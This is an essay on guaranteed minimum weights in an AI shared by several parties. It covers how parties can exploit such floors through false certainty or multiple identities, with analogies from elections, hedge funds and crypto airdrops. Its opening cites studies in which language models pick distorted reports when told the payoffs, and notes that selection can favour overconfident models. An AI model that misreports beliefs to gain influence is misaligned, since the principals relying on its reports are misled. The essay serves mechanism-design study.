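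This suggests that a model's caution may only show that it hasn't worked out the incentive. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) provides similar evidence from models choosing between truthful and distorted reports under different auditing rules. When the models were given the expected payoff of each report, they almost always picked the one with the highest expected payoff, whether it was truthful or distorted. When they had to work out the best choice from a description of the rule, they followed the incentive much less. A principal who wanted to exploit a floor could tell its model the payoffs.

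Other experiments studied models' attitudes to risk but didn't test a limit on losses. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models predict whether other models would answer questions correctly, with or without play-money incentives. Accuracy was 79.1% without the incentives and 81.5% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models choices between bets and found that many seemed to value a payoff in proportion to the number of units. A model with that attitude would choose the highest average weight, and in the earlier calculations such a party gains from false certainty over a wider range than one with logarithmic values. But the tests used mostly middling probabilities, and choices between bets may not predict what a model does as an agent.

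Selection could produce recklessness even if nobody trains for it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* considers a test with many questions that depend on the 2024 US election. A good forecaster would allow for both results, but a model that treated one as certain would have about an even chance of beating it on the whole set. If many models take the test, the top scorer is likely to be overconfident, and people tend to keep using the top scorer. It is unclear whether current models deliberately bet on one result in this way. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models became more cautious as risks to the whole group increased, but that cautious models could lose influence to bolder ones. Principals competing for weight might therefore replace a careful model even if it gave them honest advice.

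### From banks to states

Moral hazard is worse in insured banks than in a shared AI. An insured bank could attract more deposits and make bigger bets under the same guarantee, whereas Bob's guarantee stays at 0.1 whatever he does. Insured savers also had little reason to watch their banks. The other parties to a shared AI do have reason to watch Bob, because they lose weight whenever he gets a top-up, but a plain floor gives them no way to act on what they see.

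Other differences make the problem worse in the shared AI. A bad loan may take years to fail, but a bad prediction usually fails within a round, so a party at its floor can gamble far more often. Because of the tipping points described earlier, a party may also gamble heavily just before an important decision and behave well the rest of the time. We couldn't predict such bursts from average figures for banks. Without added penalties or oversight, a clipped floor probably tempts a party at its minimum to gamble more than deposit insurance tempts a failing bank.

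Concern for reputation discourages risk-taking, and it is likely to matter more to states than to most banks. Governments deal with each other on trade, defence and much else, and one that kept declaring certainty and being wrong would lose credibility in all of it. This should discourage the crudest lies, but it does less to discourage milder ones. If Bob's weight is at a floor of 0.1 and he says that an event with a 10% chance of happening has a 90% chance, his weight rises to 0.5 if it happens, compared with 0.526 if he had claimed certainty. He keeps about 94% of the expected gain from claiming certainty, and can still say afterwards that he had allowed for being wrong. Reputation also restrains a party only if the others know which claims are its own, which they may not if one party can pose as several.

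## What does a party gain by splitting into many protected identities?

A party that poses as several can hide its record, and if every participant has a guaranteed minimum weight, it also gains another guarantee with each extra identity. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, *The Sybil Attack*. Such networks often keep copies of a file on several people's computers so that no single dishonest person can destroy it. This protection fails if one person's machine holds all the copies under different names.

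Douceur proved four results about the difficulty of telling such identities apart. A network can demand that each identity solve a puzzle that takes up all the resources of a weak computer, but a computer with ten times those resources can then pass as ten identities. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, even a weak computer can present as many identities as it likes by passing the tests one after another. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't help, because a large enough group of fakes can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that in any large network without a trusted authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible in practice. Puzzles would suit a floor especially badly, because parties would receive guarantees in proportion to their resources.

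### Splitting without a floor

Under the bare rule, a party gains nothing by dividing its weight. Suppose Bob has a weight of w and divides it between two identities with weights w₁ and w₂, which report probabilities q₁ and q₂. Let q be the weighted average of the two reports, (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂) ÷ w, and let A be the sum of everyone else's weights, each multiplied by the probability that party gave to the event. If the event happens, Bob's total is

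(w₁q₁ + w₂q₂) ÷ (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + A) = wq ÷ (wq + A)

which is exactly what a single identity would have after reporting q. If the event doesn't happen, the same holds with 1 − q in place of q. The argument works for any number of identities, and it applies again in every later round with the new weights. It also covers the AI's decisions. If the two identities have the same interests, the AI adds up their expected utilities, and the total is the same as for one party that holds the averaged belief.

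Suppose Bob has two identities with influence 0.1 each, one certain that a fair coin will land heads and the other certain that it will land tails, while everyone else reports 50%. Whichever is right rises to 0.2 and the other falls to zero, so Bob's total stays at 0.2.

The proof assumes that Bob divides weight he already has. If each new identity brings its own starting weight, splitting helps even without a floor. The Weighted-Score Update of Freeman and colleagues, for instance, starts each of K experts at 1/K. If one of five parties registered as six identities, it would start with 0.6 instead of 0.2. Evidence can erase this advantage, though it can't take away a floor. The extra identities multiply the party's odds against the others by six, and forecasts as poor as Bob's in the shipment example would cancel that in five or six rounds.

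### More identities, more floors

If each identity has a floor of e, then k identities together always have a weight of at least ke. With a floor of 0.1, five parties have guarantees worth 0.5 in total. If one of them splits into six identities, there are ten guarantees, which use up all the weight. That leaves no weight to win by predicting well and none to guarantee to an eleventh identity.

The parties could avoid this by setting aside a fixed total and dividing it equally. A party that splits then dilutes everyone else's guarantee. The table assumes five parties set aside a total of 0.5 and only one splits.

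| Identities of the splitting party | Its guaranteed weight | Guaranteed weight of each other party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.417 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.481 | 0.005 |

The first extra identity adds the most influence, and a party's combined guarantee can't exceed the 0.5 set aside, however many identities it creates. But that is enough to defeat the purpose of the floor. With a guaranteed weight of 0.3, the splitting party can make the AI give up 1 unit of the others' utility for every 2.3 units the party claims to save, compared with 1 for every 9 at a weight of 0.1. The honest parties also lose protection. In the earlier example, Bob needed a weight of about 4.8% to stop a plan worth 5 to Alice, even if he was certain to lose 100. If one party has seven identities, each other party's guarantee drops to 4.5%, which is too low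 to stop that plan.

Prize contests have the same weakness. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) study contests that anyone, including an AI agent, can enter under any name. In one of their examples, a sponsor divides $600 equally among all entrants whose improvements add up to at least 3 points. Carol has improved the best score by 4 points, and Alice by 10, in two steps of 5. Each receives $300. If Alice submits her two steps under different names, she collects $400 and Carol only $200. Zanolini and Le also applied one contest's published prize schedule to the record of who had improved its best score, and found that one solver could have gained $4,167 out of $20,000 by using three identities. They don't claim that anybody did this. A threshold limits how many names can earn an entrant a share, because each name has to reach it separately, but an unconditional floor has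 no such limit.

If all five parties in the table split into six identities, each is again guaranteed 0.1, but any party that alone stopped splitting would lose some of its guarantee. Suppose an identity costs its owner as much as losing 0.001 of weight, and a party values weight in proportion to its amount. Each party then does best to create 80 identities if the other four do the same. Each is still guaranteed only 0.1, and has spent the equivalent of 0.08 of weight to keep it.

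The knowledge-base protocol described earlier gives every agent a minimum voting weight. Johnson argues that an operator with m false identities gains at most a constant times m times that minimum, because new identities start at the minimum and rise above it only by making contributions that other agents accept. Johnson offers only an informal sketch of a proof, and warns that the bound gives little protection in practice. A program can easily create thousands of agents, and enough of them can outweigh the established members. Making newcomers wait before they gain influence does little to stop a patient attacker. An operator can also get around the protocol's maximum weight by spreading its influence over several identities that each stay below it. Johnson's simulations used a fixed population of 100 agents, so they don't test any of this.

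The worry that a party could easily create many identities is realistic. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. According to the same framework, an attacker can take over agents that belong to others instead of inventing identities.

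### Betting on both sides

A clipped floor allows a second kind of gain, which can exceed the minimum times the number of identities. The table shows what happens in the coin example if Bob's two identities now have a clipped floor of 0.1 each and the coin lands heads.

| | Before | After the update | After the top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity certain of heads | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Identity certain of tails | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
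| Everyone else | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

If it lands tails, the two identities swap places. Either way, Bob's total rises from 0.20 to 0.28. He knows nothing about the coin that the others don't, and he takes no risk. The update alone would have left him with 0.20, as the proof requires, so the whole gain comes from the top-up. The top-up gives the losing identity 0.10, taking 0.02 from Bob's other identity and 0.08 from the other parties.

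Bob does worse without splitting. In the earlier comparison of floor designs, he had a single identity with a weight of 0.2 and the same clipped floor. False certainty about a coin toss gave him an average weight of 0.217 and left him at 0.1 half the time. Two identities at the floor could also back the same side of an event, but even with the most favourable odds their combined weight averages only 0.276, and a loss leaves it at 0.20. With three identities and an event with three equally likely results, Bob can back all three results and raise his combined weight from 0.30 to 0.44 in one round.

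Bob can then do it again. After the first toss, one identity has 0.18 and the other 0.10. Suppose he has the larger one claim heads and the smaller one tails, both with certainty. His total rises to 0.40 if the coin lands heads and to 0.296 if it lands tails, so he still can't lose. In the third round, he could. If he has reached 0.40 and both identities claim certainty again, his total becomes either 0.55 or 0.325.

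Bob can remove even that risk if the larger identity moderates its claim. The smaller identity still says that tails is certain, and the larger one reports whatever probability of heads brings their weighted average to 50%. With weights of 0.30 and 0.10, it reports 67%. By the proof above, the update then leaves Bob's total at 0.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If it lands heads, the smaller identity also gets a top-up, which raises his total to 0.46.

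Each full top-up takes a tenth of the other parties' weight, so five top-ups reduce that weight from 0.8 to 0.47 and give Bob a majority. The first top-up is certain and each later one has at least an even chance, so he needs no more than nine rounds on average. He never ends a round with less weight than he started with. This assumes that the others keep reporting 50% and stay above their own floors, and that Bob can predict their reports. Splitting is still much worse for the other parties than the single free option described earlier, because a lone party whose gamble has paid off must risk its winnings to gain more.

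The others would find the scheme hard to recognise. A single party that claimed heads and tails with equal certainty would look absurd, but two identities that did so would seem to disagree in the ordinary way, as Alice and Bob do over the colour of the cake. Two real parties at their minimum could also agree to take opposite sides, and they wouldn't have to share the winnings, since neither can end up below 0.1. Checking who is behind each identity can therefore prevent the dilution of guarantees, but to prevent this kind of betting the parties would have to change the floor.

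### What fixed share and ring-fencing change

Under fixed share or a ring-fenced floor, a party gains nothing by betting on both sides. Either design makes an identity's weight a constant plus a fixed multiple of its weight under the bare rule. The total for two identities is therefore two constants plus the same multiple of their combined weight under the bare rule, and opposite bets can't change that combined weight. Suppose Bob ring-fences half of each identity's 0.1. When the coin lands heads, one identity's contested 0.05 doubles to 0.10 and the other's falls to zero. With the two ring-fenced amounts of 0.05, Bob's total is still 0.20.

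But both designs make dilution worse. Suppose again that five parties set aside a total of 0.5, this time starting with a weight of 0.2 each, and that one party divides its weight among six identities. After the split, everyone agrees on every forecast, so nobody gains or loses by predicting.

| Design | Weight as one identity | As six, after one round | As six, after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
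| Clipped floor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ring-fenced floor | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fixed share | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Under the clipped floor, each of the six identities starts at 0.033 and the rule raises it to 0.05. A party's earned weight counts towards its minimum, so the rule adds only the difference. Under the ring-fenced floor, the guarantee is added on top of earned weight, so the party keeps its contested 0.1 and also gets a guaranteed 0.3.

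Splitting does the most damage under fixed share, which redistributes half of all weight equally among identities every round. This moves each party's weight towards its share of the identities, and one party holds six of the ten. If that party forecasts badly, its weight will settle lower, but never below 0.3. The designs that are safest against reckless claims are therefore the most exposed to splitting, which makes it more important to know how many parties there really are.

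The proof by Freeman and colleagues that a guaranteed share preserves the incentive to forecast honestly also assumes a fixed number of parties. It requires that no expert can alter that share, but an expert can change everyone's share by registering again. Such an expert still has no reason to misreport probabilities, but does have a reason to pose as several forecasters.

### Rules that resist splitting

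Some betting rules provably give no advantage to extra identities. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, describe the one on which Freeman and colleagues later based the Weighted-Score Update. Each player receives

payout = stake × (1 + own score − average score)

where a proper scoring rule gives scores between 0 and 1, and each player's stake determines how much their score counts in the average. If one player places two bets with the same forecast, both get the same score, and the average depends only on their combined stake. The player therefore receives the same total however they divide it. This proof of what Lambert and colleagues call sybilproofness covers only identical forecasts. For different forecasts, they have a separate result that a group of players maximises its expected total only if every member reports the truth.

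Under the Weighted-Score Update, Bob therefore loses by betting on both sides. With quadratic loss and a step size of 0.5, his two opposite claims about the coin reduce his total from 0.20 to 0.18, whichever way it lands. The rule penalises two extreme forecasts more heavily than the moderate forecast they average to, and the missing 0.02 goes to the parties who reported 50%. Yiling Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014) point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that the same effect lets somebody make a guaranteed profit when players disagree, by betting on a forecast in a certain range. They regard this as a defect, because the money doesn't always go to the best-informed players, and propose a family of rules without it. Here the effect is useful because it discourages a party from contradicting itself.

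A clipped floor cancels that penalty. If the rule lifts the losing identity back to 0.1, Bob's total becomes 0.211 instead of 0.18. The gain is much smaller than the 0.08 under the bare rule, but he still can't lose.

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014), a later paper by the same group, studies betting rules that ignore players' names, reward accuracy, give no benefit for dividing a stake, and depend only on each player's fraction of the total stake. If payouts also change smoothly with forecasts, only one rule meets these conditions, apart from an adjustable number between 0 and 1. That number sets how much of each stake is at risk, as the step size does in the Weighted-Score Update.

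If the number is below 1, players always keep at least a fixed fraction of their stake in each round, however wrong they are. With a value of 0.5, they keep at least half. Splitting can't increase this guarantee, because it is proportional to what a player already has. But the guarantee isn't a floor on influence, because a party that loses half its weight in each of ten rounds has only about a thousandth of it left.

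Lambert and colleagues also write that a more generous guarantee, under which nobody can ever lose, "rewards uninformed and even misinformed experts" and encourages false identities. A party at a clipped floor is in the same position, because it cannot lose any more influence. They similarly criticize an earlier betting rule in which every forecaster has the same stake, because a forecaster can get more by entering under several names.

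Results from noisy contests support the point about losses. Zanolini and Le prove that when measurements contain random noise, any payment rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back must also pay something, on average, for a change that does nothing. An entrant who can use any number of names can collect this payment repeatedly. In their simulation of a contest with a $20,000 budget, an entrant who submitted 100 copies of the current best solution took $6,172 on average, even though the organisers measured each accepted entry again before paying for it.

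### Could a cleverer formula protect small parties?

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) ask how a system like Bitcoin should divide a reward among the people who contribute computing power to it. They require that the rule ignore names, pay out the whole reward, and let nobody gain by splitting into several identities or by merging with others and sharing the proceeds. They prove that the only rule that meets these conditions is to pay everyone in proportion to what they contribute.

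Any rule that isn't proportional fails at least one requirement. Dividing the reward in proportion to the square roots of the contributions helps small contributors but makes splitting profitable. Using squares instead makes splitting unprofitable but rewards merging. Chen and colleagues also consider rules that hold back part of the reward, and under a slightly stricter condition on merging, only scaled-down versions of the proportional rule qualify.

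A floor deliberately gives parties with bad records more weight than they have earned. Suppose Alice's and Bob's records alone would give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. They agree to divide 0.4 of the weight equally and the remaining 0.6 in proportion to their records, so Alice gets 0.74 and Bob gets 0.26. If Alice then splits into nine identities, each with a ninth of her record, all ten identities, including Bob's, look exactly alike. Any rule that treats indistinguishable identities equally and distributes all the weight must give each of them 0.1. Alice's identities then hold 0.9 in total and Bob holds 0.1, the same as without a floor.

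So accurate parties also have a reason to split, even if they only want to keep what they have earned. No formula based only on identities and their records can prevent this. The parties would have to attach the guarantee to named principals, however many identities each one uses, which requires knowing who is behind every identity.

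## Where has splitting to collect guaranteed shares happened?

Nobody has reported a party splitting to gain control of a shared AI, but people have split under other rules that give something to each separate name. The best evidence comes from elections, because officials publish the results and the political parties were often open about what they were doing.

### Cheap seats in Colombia and Hong Kong

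Until 2002, Colombia elected its House of Representatives by a formula called the Hare quota with largest remainders. Hong Kong used the same formula from 1998 for the directly elected half of its legislature. The quota is the number of votes in a district divided by the number of seats. Each list of candidates gets a seat for every full quota of votes. Any seats left over go to the lists with the most votes remaining, one seat per list, so a list can win one of these seats with less than a full quota.

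Carey (2017), in *Electoral Formula and Fragmentation in Hong Kong*, gives an example with 1,000 votes and six seats, which makes the quota about 167 votes. Lists A, B, C and D receive 405, 325, 185 and 85 votes. A wins two seats with two full quotas, but its 72 spare votes are too few to win a third. D wins a leftover seat with only 85 votes. If A's supporters had divided evenly among three lists of 135 votes, each of those lists would have won a leftover seat and D would have won nothing. Under this formula, a party wastes votes whenever it uses a full quota to win a seat.

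Colombian parties could run several lists in the same district, a tactic they called "operation wasps", after the idea that a swarm of small attackers does better than one large one. In Bogotá in 2002, 256 lists competed for 18 seats. No list reached the full quota of 5.6% of the vote, so every seat went to a list with less than that.

In Hong Kong, the Democratic Party first ran more than one list in a district in 2000, and by 2012 the largest pro-Beijing party, the DAB, was doing so in three districts. The South China Morning Post's *electoral system confuses voters* judged that splitting had worked for the Democrats in 2008 and for the DAB in 2012. The pro-democracy and pro-Beijing camps each won about half of their seats with full quotas in the first three elections, but only three of their combined 34 seats that way in 2012. The largest party's share of the vote fell from 43% in 1998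 to 17% in 2016.

Some of this fragmentation came from real quarrels, so the falling share overstates how much parties split on purpose. Carey tested the incentive separately by merging all the pro-democracy votes in each district and repeating the count for 2008, 2012 and 2016. On average, the merged camp would have won no more than its proportional share of seats, while much smaller lists would have won more than theirs. This simulation assumes that people would have voted for the same camp either way.

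Colombia's Congress passed a reform in 2003 that first applied to congressional elections in 2006. It limited each party to one list per district, banned people from belonging to more than one party, and replaced the seat allocation formula with D'Hondt's, which divides each list's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the highest results. In Carey's example, A would win three seats with a single list but lose one of them to B if it split into two equal lists. The reform necessarily reduced the number of lists, and candidates from the same party began competing within their list instead.

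D'Hondt ends the reward for splitting by removing the discount for small lists, so D gets no seat. The parties to a shared AI couldn't copy this without giving up much of the protection they wanted from a guaranteed minimum. Hong Kong kept its formula until a general overhaul of the legislature in 2021 created ten new constituencies. The DAB won one seat in each, according to The Standard's *DAB remains dominant force*.

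### South Korea's satellite parties

South Korea's rule was closer to a guaranteed minimum. A reform passed in December 2019 reserved 30 of the National Assembly's 300 seats for parties whose district wins fell short of their share of the list vote. In the 2020 election, voters filled 253 seats in single-member districts and the other 47, including those 30, from party lists.

Suppose a party wins 30% of the list vote, which corresponds to 90 of the 300 seats. If it has already won 120 districts, it gets no compensatory seats. But if its supporters give their list votes to an allied party that runs in no districts, the ally appears to be 90 seats short and can claim a large share of the 30 compensatory seats.

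OxPol, a politics blog at the University of Oxford, reports that the main conservative party, which had opposed the reform, set up a satellite party to run only for list seats and ran its own candidates only in the districts. The governing Democratic Party protested and then did the same. Voters could tell which satellite belonged to which party by the near-identical branding, although the election commission had blocked an earlier plan to reuse the conservative party's name with the word "proportional" added.

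The two satellites won 36 of the 47 list seats. Under the old rule in 2016, the two main parties had won 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Satellite Parties of Democratic and United Party's Trick*. The votes were different in 2016, so the rise doesn't exactly measure the effect of splitting. *Mixed electoral systems* (Salamon, Kaminski and Flis, 2026) cites a more direct estimate that the Democratic Party's satellite won 17 seats in 2020 when the party was entitled to 6. The Justice Party, a small party that had campaigned for the reform, got only five list seats for 9.67% of the list vote.

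Both main parties set up satellite parties again in 2024. The Democratic Party's leader apologised for failing to get satellites banned and, in the same speech, announced a new one, because the other side was already creating its own. The Korea Times (2024) quoted him as saying, "There is no way we can stop them". The Democratic Party's satellite won 14 list seats and its rival's won 18, according to election commission figures in The Korea Times' *Main opposition secures large majority in elections, crushes ruling party* (2024). On the estimate cited by Salamon and colleagues, the Democratic Party was entitled to none of its 14. A new party still won 12 list seats without a satellite, but the Justice Party won no seats.

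Moon and Kim (2025), in *The paradox of the mixed semi-compensatory system in South Korea*, found that the parties won nearly the same seats as they would have under the old rule. Both main parties had split, which cancelled the protection for smaller parties.

Nothing has stopped South Korea's satellite parties so far. In 2021, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the 2020 election, as The Asia Business Daily's *Participation of Proportional Satellite Parties in General Election Is Not Illegal* reports. In 2023, 53 Democratic lawmakers asked their party to back a ban. The Asia Business Daily's *Democrats 53 Members Demand Party Consensus on 'Satellite Party Prevention Act'* describes one bill that would have required any party with district candidates to nominate at least 20% as many list candidates. In September 2026, the Korean journalist 이 reported in *용혜인이 쏘아올린 위성정당 논란..선거제 개편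 재논의로* that the law still allowed satellite parties and that politicians were again discussing a change.

Satellites would work well against a clipped floor, which also depends on what each identity has already earned. In the earlier example, five parties set aside a total of 0.5, and one with a weight of 0.2 divided it evenly among six identities, which raised that party's total to 0.30. If it instead keeps all its weight in one identity and registers five empty ones, the floor lifts each empty identity to 0.05 and shrinks every other weight by a quarter to make room. The party then has 0.15 in its main identity and 0.25 in its satellites, for a total of 0.40.

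Bochsler counts four other countries where major parties gained seats this way: Albania, Lesotho, Venezuela and Italy. Italy deducted votes from a party's list whenever its candidates won districts, so by 2001 parties were registering their district candidates under decoy lists that hardly anyone voted for. Salamon and colleagues report that the deduction from Forza Italia's list fell from 3.7 million votes in 1994 to 0.3 million in 2001. New Zealand has banned decoy parties.

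Salamon and colleagues also observe that the tactic is easy to adopt because it "does not feel like lying". A voter who supports a party in the district vote and its satellite party in the list vote is voting sincerely both times. Similarly, a party to a shared AI could report its true beliefs through each of its six identities and still collect a guarantee for each one.

A better formula probably can't solve this in elections either. In *Proportional Representation and Vote Splitting in Mixed Electoral Systems*, Ju, Shin and Jeon show that no formula for mixed systems like South Korea's can both fully resist vote splitting and match seat shares to vote shares as closely as possible. Their result resembles the earlier theorem on dividing block rewards.

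### Hedge funds that don't share their losses

A hedge fund manager typically takes 20% of a fund's profits and pays nothing back after a loss, so each fund's fee has a minimum of zero. Suppose a firm runs two funds, one of which gains $30 million while the other loses $20 million. A single fund with the same investments would gain $10 million and pay the firm $2 million, but the two funds pay it $6 million. If the funds took opposite sides of the same bet, the firm would gain in the same way Bob did by backing both heads and tails, while someone who invested equally in both funds would make nothing and still pay a fee.

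Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, measured what investors paid in performance fees at 5,917 funds from 1995 to 2016. The contracts set the fee at an average of 19.0% of profits, but investors paid $113.3 billion on combined profits of $228.2 billion, or 49.6%. In 2008, the funds lost $147 billion before fees and still collected $4.4 billion in performance fees. The next table breaks down the 49.6% rate.

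| What the calculation includes | Fees as a share of profits |
|---|---|
| Only profits that the same fund didn't later lose | 19.1% |
| Also losses that funds never recovered | 34.5% |
| Also fees paid on profits that funds later lost | 49.6% |

The second row shows how much investors lose because one fund's losses can't reduce another fund's fees. It covers the whole industry, and many of the winning and losing funds belonged to different firms, so it doesn't show how much any firm gained by splitting. Ben-David and colleagues say that charging fees on each fund separately gives firms a reason to keep strategies in separate funds, but that investors may also want them separate. They had to estimate the fees from returns reported after fees, but their main result held when they varied the assumptions.

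Most hedge funds have a high-water mark, which stops the manager from charging performance fees until the fund has recovered its earlier losses. But this protection ends when the fund closes, and funds below their mark were three to four times as likely to close. Investors in the closed funds lost the right to earn back $126.9 billion without paying performance fees. That right would have saved them $24.2 billion if the funds had fully recovered, though many probably never would have. Jonathan Cornish, a fund manager who used to choose funds for investors, says some managers close and reopen a few years later under a new firm name. A party to a shared AI could likewise leave after its weight collapsed and rejoin under a new name, if the agreement gave newcomers a fresh starting weight.

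Private equity funds often charge the same 20%, but Ben-David and colleagues estimate that their investors paid about 22%. Cornish argues that performance fees based on the result over a fund's whole life suit long-lived private funds better. Settling less often gives a manager fewer chances to collect fees on gains that later disappear. Managers still have a reason to run several funds, though, and Cornish notes that private equity firms usually do.

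### Free tokens for every account

Cryptocurrency projects often hold airdrops, in which they give free tokens to accounts that have used their software. Anyone can open many accounts and claim tokens with each.

Liu (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, studied 193,701 addresses, of which 23,240 (12%) were labelled as Sybil addresses. Liu, who works in the risk department of the crypto exchange Binance, trained a program to recognise Sybil addresses from public transaction records. The program uses the network of transfers around each address and the times when the address made its first transaction, first received money for transaction fees, took part in the airdrop and made its last transaction. Addresses run by one person tend to go through these stages in similar ways.

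The program scored above 0.9 on both precision (the share of flagged addresses that are Sybil addresses) and recall (the share of Sybil addresses that it flags). At exactly 0.9 on both, it would miss about 2,300 of the 23,240 Sybil addresses and wrongly flag about 2,300 of the 170,000 honest ones, so it made fewer errors than that when judged against the labels. But if a careful cheat escaped labelling and the program missed them too, its scores would not fall. We also can't infer from the 12% how many people were behind the Sybil addresses.

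An earlier study, *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (Liu and Zhu, 2022), looked for groups of accounts that received tokens from the same source and then behaved alike. It reports that all the accounts it detected had similar activity and regular transfers. Since the method searches for those patterns, this is weak evidence that it caught the right people. Detection can save a project money if it happens before the tokens are distributed. In a shared AI, a false alarm could take away an honest party's protection, which is much worse than missing out on free tokens.

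### AI agents with many identities

The clearest observation about AI agents so far comes from Moltbook, a social network where researchers could find only about one human for every ninety agents. This ratio shows how easily one person can run many agents, but it isn't evidence of splitting to collect a guarantee. People can have ordinary reasons to run several agents, and Moltbook accounts don't come with a guaranteed share of control.

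The other recent work, by Johnson on shared knowledge bases and by Zanolini and Le on prize contests, consists of proofs, calculations and simulations. There seems to be no published case of an AI agent or its owner creating extra identities to collect guaranteed shares of influence over a shared system.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have. One organisation may control them all, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A shared AI with named principals belongs in the second group, where somebody can set conditions for joining. But the framework leaves out cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so it would not cover a party that broke them by secretly registering six identities. The paper also lists standards for agent identity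 as an area that still needs work.

### How these cases differ from a floor

In the elections, the funds and the airdrops, each name received a separate benefit, and adding a name took little compared with what it could gain. Each setting also had limits that a simple guaranteed minimum would lack.

| Case | What an extra identity could bring | What limited the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Party lists in Colombia and Hong Kong | A seat for less than a full quota | Each list needed enough votes of its own |
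| Satellite parties in South Korea | Compensation that ignored the main party's district wins | The satellite needed list votes, and only 30 seats were compensatory in 2020 |
| Separate hedge funds | A fee that other funds' losses couldn't reduce | Each fund needed investors, who could leave |
| Airdrop accounts | Another grant of tokens | Each account had to use the software and pay transaction fees |

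Under an unconditional floor, an identity with no record and no supporters would get its minimum in every round of the agreement.

Political parties also risk losing control of their own offshoots. Colombian legislators competed with other lists from their own party as hard as they competed with their opponents. Salamon and colleagues report that Germany's Christian Democrats considered using their Bavarian sister party to gain seats in the 1970s, but dropped the plan because the two would have competed with each other. A principal that runs six software identities faces no such rivalry, so it could split further and coordinate better than any party has.

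A few states or companies sharing an AI could check each other far more closely than an airdrop's organisers can check 190,000 anonymous accounts. But South Korean voters knew who was behind each satellite party, and the satellites still took most of the list seats because the law treated them as separate parties. An agreement must therefore also require identities with the same owner to share one guarantee, even if everyone knows who owns each identity.

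## Can the guarantee be tied to real parties instead of accounts?

An agreement can make accounts with the same owner share one guarantee by listing the founding parties and giving a minimum weight to each of them and nobody else. The signed list serves as the trusted authority that Douceur's networks lacked. If Bob then opens five more accounts, his minimum stays the same.

The list works as long as the parties stay the same. Over the years some will merge, break up or hand over to a successor, so the agreement needs a rule for each case.

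### When a party divides or merges

Suppose five founders are each guaranteed a minimum influence of 0.1, which leaves 0.5 to compete for, and one founder is a state that splits in two. If each successor state gets a full minimum, the two together are guaranteed 0.2 and the contested share shrinks to 0.4. If they share the old minimum equally, each is guaranteed 0.05.

Giving each new state a full minimum seems fair if their interests really differ, but it would also reward a state that divides on paper and keeps both halves under one leadership. Either kind of state can present a treaty of separation, two governments and two forecasting teams, so a rule that relies on such evidence must give both pairs the same total influence. If a genuine pair deserves 0.2 and a sham pair 0.1, that total must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

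Two seats in the United Nations General Assembly first gave one party extra votes and later represented separate parties. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained the seats for two of its republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia, and so controlled three votes. When it broke up in 1991, the two republics became independent states and kept their seats.

Mergers create the opposite problem. If two founders merge and keep only one minimum, their combined guarantee drops from 0.2 to 0.1, so they would do better to stay formally separate and act together. If merged founders keep all their minimums, a rich founder can buy up weak ones for their guarantees, and would hold a guaranteed 0.4 after absorbing three others.

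To make sham splits and sham separations pointless, the total guarantee must stay the same when parties split or merge. Successors divide what their predecessor had, and merged parties keep the sum. The minimum then works like shares in a company, which an owner can divide or sell, and the agreement can no longer promise every party 10%. If a state with 10% breaks into three, each successor gets about 3.3%, less than the 4.8% Bob needed to block a plan that was certain to leave him 100 worse off.

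The parties could instead vote on each case, but the other parties would have a reason to reject even a genuine successor. For example, a founder that holds half of the contested part loses 0.05 of weight when a sixth guaranteed minimum takes effect. It is probably easier to agree on a rule at the start, when nobody knows which parties will divide.

A closed list also shuts out newcomers. To admit some, the parties could require each applicant to have something expensive, such as a registered office or a data centre. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can cost a cheat much less than it seems to, because several identities can share the same office. Suppose an office costs 100 and can serve ten companies, each of which also pays a fee of 5. Twenty companies with their own offices would pay 2,100, but one owner can register twenty companies at two offices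 for 300. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates based on one phone number per account overstated the cost of fake accounts by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A strict enough limit on how many identities may share an office removes the saving.

### Proving that somebody is a distinct person

When the parties are individual people, they can prove that they are distinct without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes how this could work. An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person at most one digital credential. The holder can then prove to an online service that they have a valid credential they haven't yet used there. They do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Each service sees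 a different pseudonym, so services and issuers can't connect a person's accounts through the credential, even if they pool their records.

An AI that served a whole city could use such credentials to give each resident one minimum. Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers, so that none has too much power over people. But a resident could get a credential from each one, and so collect three minimums if the city accepted three issuers.

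These credentials don't help when the parties are firms or states. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, not the legal sense that includes corporations. A firm with 1,000 employees can present 1,000 valid credentials, each belonging to a different real person. The credentials' privacy protects individuals, but it is a drawback here because the other parties need to know who controls an account.

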